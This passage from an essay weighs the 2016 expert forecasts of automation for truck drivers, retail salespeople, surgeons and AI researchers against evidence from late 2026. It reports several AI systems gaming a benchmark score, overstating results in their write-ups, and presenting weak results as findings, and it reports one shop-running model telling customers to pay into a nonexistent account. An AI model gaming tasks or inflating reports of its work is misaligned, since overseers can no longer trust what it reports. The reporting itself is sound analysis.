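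Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main ingredient was already known. The example is encouraging for automation, but it relies on hindsight. In 2015 researchers had many other ingredients to combine, and most combinations would have been useless.

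Results are also harder to check in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, but finding out whether a training method is better requires training models with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this delay among the bottlenecks in AI research, along with the ambiguous goals that researchers have to manage. Even if machines came up with ideas a thousand times faster, the time needed to run experiments would soon limit progress.

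Erdil's doubts are about the same limit. If a company has a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, an intelligence explosion requires better AI to find ways to use the chips more efficiently, the resulting AI to find still more, and so on through many factors of ten before the gains run out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify high confidence. This argument is mainly about what happens after automation, so a person could agree with Kokotajlo that AI companies will automate their research in 2027 and with Erdil that progress will then speed up only moderately.

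The 2023 survey provides some support for Erdil's view. It asked respondents how much less AI would have advanced over the previous decade if each of five inputs had separately been halved. They thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least. Automation would mainly add research effort. But Grace and colleagues received so many answers of 0% and 100% that they suspect some people misunderstood the question. The effect of halving research effort is also weak evidence for the effect of multiplying it by a thousand.

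On the other side, Patel cites evidence that AI has already sped up work inside the companies. Anthropic reported that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. This is stronger evidence than an analogy with mathematics because it comes from AI research itself. However, it is limited to well-scoped tasks, which someone has to define first. A participant in METR's 2025 pilot had similarly said that novelty and open-ended planning seem important for accelerating research, and that tests made of day-long tasks don't capture them well.

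Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar jobs, because models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. The early date is for AI research in particular, where companies can measure whether a new method helps. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove many of the remaining weaknesses fairly quickly, such as the need for far more data than a person uses. On this view, AI research is automated first, and that makes most other jobs automatable. The 2016 respondents expected the reverse order, with truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons all automated decades before AI researchers.

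## What machines could do in the four jobs by late 2026

The 2016 respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do a whole job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. More than ten years later, there is no good evidence that machines can do this for any of the four jobs, though they can do much more of some jobs than of others.

To check the forecasts, it is more useful to ask how much of the job a machine does alone, how well, and at what cost than to count the machines in use. Machines may be able to do a job before companies deploy them widely, and a company with patient investors can operate machines that cost more than the workers they replace. However, companies rarely publish the cost.

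A forecast isn't wrong just because its 50% date passes without the event, since even a perfect forecaster should see half of such dates pass. Suppose one person gave truck driving a 50% chance of becoming automatable by the end of 2027 and another gave it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the evidence favours the second person by a factor of only 1.8, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 50%. If the first person had said 90%, the factor would be 9. Among the 2016 respondents who supplied dates, the median date for a 90% chance was 2036 for both truck drivers and retail salespeople, so a strong test of those forecasts is still ten years away.

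### Truck drivers

The aggregate forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will be able to do truck drivers' jobs by 2027. The leading company on public highways is Aurora Innovation of Pittsburgh, which began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. A few weeks later Paccar, which makes the trucks, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the cab. Aurora said that the request had no safety or technical cause and that the observer did not drive, so the number of trucks running with empty cabs that year understates what the technology could do.

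In July 2026 Aurora launched trucks from another manufacturer with nobody in the front seats, though a roadside assistance worker sometimes rides in the back. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports ten driverless routes across the southern United States and nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June. Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, reports that the total had passed half a million miles by September.

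In February, Aurora reported that its system had caused no collisions in its first 250,000 miles, about what one long-haul driver covers in two and a half years. That is encouraging, but the record is too short to show whether the system is safer than human drivers when it comes to fatal crashes, because large trucks in the United States are involved in only one or two per 100 million miles.

Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reports that fog, rain and heavy wind kept Aurora's fleet off the road about 40% of the time in 2025. Aurora says that software released in February 2026 can handle these conditions, but the company's routes avoid the northern states, where trucks drive through snow and ice every winter. The system also did better between freight terminals than on routes to customers' own sites, which still needed a safety operator in February.

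Aurora's competitor Kodiak AI started in an easier place, the oil-producing Permian Basin, where some of its trucks haul freight with nobody behind the wheel. In September 2026 its trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston still carried an observer, but they were completing the trip without the observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of the year.

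A truck driver's job also includes inspecting the truck, coupling trailers, securing loads and dealing with breakdowns. For example, Paxton (2026) notes in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that the law requires roadside flares after some breakdowns, and a truck with no one aboard cannot set them out. A freight company can give most of these duties to staff at its terminals and still spend less on drivers. But the survey's definition allows no human help, so under a strict reading, this would not count as automating the job.

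There is little evidence on cost. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Aurora had 25 trucks operating in July, earned $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. Most of the loss came from research and development, so it is a poor guide to the cost of running one more truck. The company's target price is more informative. From 2027, Aurora wants to move customers toward owning the trucks and paying it only for the driving system, at more than $0.85 a mile, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group, puts drivers' wages and benefits at about a dollar a mile.

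At that price the machine would be slightly cheaper than a driver, and it needs no rest. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles long, farther than one person may legally drive in a day. However, Aurora might have set its target price below cost to win customers, and they would still have to pay someone to do the rest of the driver's job. Machines could well pass the survey's test for driving on southern highways by 2027, but probably not for the whole job.

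### Retail salespeople

Selling goods and handling them are very different problems for a machine. Anthropic tested selling in 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. In *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes below cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account that did not exist.

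Newer models with better tools for tracking costs mostly made a profit in a second phase later that year, though people could still talk them into bad deals. When The Wall Street Journal tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, and it lost more than $1,000.

These trials probably make machines look worse at selling than they are. Many of the customers were trying to trick the model, the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and most of the expensive mistakes involved pricing and purchasing, which are usually a manager's job. Answering questions and recommending products are easier. A customer's preference for a human salesperson doesn't count against the machine either, because survey respondents were told to ignore advantages that come from being human.

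The physical work is a more serious obstacle to automating retail sales. Salespeople fetch shoes in another size, tidy shelves and refold clothes. One of the 2016 milestone tasks was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee. In the AI Impacts results, the median forecast gave this an even chance of happening within 5.5 years, by late 2021. In 2022 the robot in Avigal and colleagues' *SpeedFolding* folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, fast for a robot but far slower than a practised employee. Robots have improved a good deal since then, but respondents were too optimistic about this part of the job.

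### Surgeons

Surgery is not yet automatable, which is consistent with the 5% chance that respondents who supplied probabilities gave it of being automatable within ten years. The most impressive autonomous operations of 2025 came from Johns Hopkins University, where Kim and colleagues built SRT-H, a system that learned from recordings of people performing the steps of an operation. One part of the system converts camera images into short written instructions, including corrections when something has gone wrong, and another part turns these into movements of a surgical robot.

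The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. In each test, it had to complete 17 steps to find the duct and the artery, clip them and cut between the clips. It succeeded all eight times without anyone taking over the controls, though it was slower than an expert surgeon. People had to set up each operation and change the instruments.

The gallbladders came from dead pigs, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. An earlier Johns Hopkins robot had stitched bowel in living pigs under supervision, but that is a narrower task. With eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31% (at 95% confidence). Surgeons seriously injure the bile duct in well under 1% of gallbladder removals, so showing that a machine is better would take hundreds or thousands of operations. The experiment covered only one stage of one common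 operation. Surgeons also decide whether to operate and what to do when the anatomy is unexpected.

### AI researchers

In 2016, the median respondent who supplied dates gave machines a 50% chance of being able to write clear, efficient code for simple algorithms, such as sorting a list, within 10 years. By the summer of 2026, AI agents could do all the programming for a research project. These agents are models that work through long tasks by themselves, writing code, running it and reacting to the results. They are much weaker at the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing questions and judging results.

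AI agents do best when a task comes with a score. In August 2026 Prime Intellect, an AI company, described a contest in which agents without internet access tried to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked were all similar to published ones. In a similar contest to train an image classifier quickly, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* found that two earlier models had mostly adjusted the length of training, while Fable added ideas of its own. As the title indicates, Fable also gamed the task, which is a risk whenever a score stands in for what people want.

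The best result against human researchers is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, which Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published the same month. Agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattering the user, in small open models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents did real research on a useful problem, but people had already identified the failures and worked out how to measure them. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, each of nine agents was similarly given its own research direction to start from.

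In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test by Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch chose models that had not been exposed to the paper, let them use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and compared the improvement they achieved with that from the human method.

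GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still gained less than the human method, even though they already had information about it.

The comparison is harsh on the agents because Epoch picked a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would not have invented it either. A fairer test would also give the task to several people who had not read the paper. Still, an AI company would have to replace its best researchers as well as its typical ones. The agents' inflated write-ups are a separate problem, because someone has to find out which of their results are real.

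Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, removed the score. They chose two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for the conference.

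The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken, but rejected them based on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with hours to spare and less than half of the model budget spent, though their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

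Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to send drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and in dozens of rounds they did not recommend acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats. They lacked the judgment to treat a bad review as a reason to start again, which is hard to teach from tasks that last an afternoon.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results and had their own preferred approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures. Each original agent's model bill was under $1,500 for six days. That is probably less than a well-paid researcher costs for the same period, even if computing for experiments adds to it, so the agents fail the survey's test mainly on quality.

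Papers by AI systems have occasionally passed peer review. Kirgis and colleagues mention that one of three submitted to a workshop in 2025 scored above the acceptance threshold, and that a main conference accepted another, whose manuscript people helped to prepare. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because acceptance depends partly on chance and a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try.

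This evidence goes out of date quickly. METR's November 2026 review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newer models still fall somewhat short, though. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

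### How the 2016 milestone forecasts have done

The milestone tasks can also be used to judge the respondents, since many of the forecast dates have passed. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that the respondents had expected nine of the 32 milestones by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

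The median forecasts scored 0.21, only a little better than always saying 50%. Making every date later by a factor of 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26, and making every date sooner by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. So respondents were not far off on average, but they were not good at predicting which tasks machines would manage first. Some outcomes are a matter of opinion, and changing the judgment on two of them moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

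That scoring came too early to include the forecasts' largest errors, which were in mathematics. The aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, by 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the best human score was 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, which might have helped the model, but the Millennium Prize proof of autumn 2026 leaves little doubt that AI can do mathematics at this level.

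The aggregate forecast put publishable theorem proving 43 years away, around 2059. The milestone requires a system that routinely and autonomously proves theorems good enough for top journals, "including generating the theorems to prove." A machine that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can surely prove lesser theorems routinely. It is less clear that machines can choose theorems worth proving, the weakness Toby Ord points to. But a publishable theorem doesn't have to open a new field, so machines have probably met this milestone, more than 30 years early.

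The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave each of these two milestones a 5% chance within ten years. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and these two are so closely related that they count as little more than one surprise. The same survey's forecasts were too early for robots folding laundry and too late for machines doing advanced mathematics, which is much closer to an AI researcher's work than to a salesperson's.
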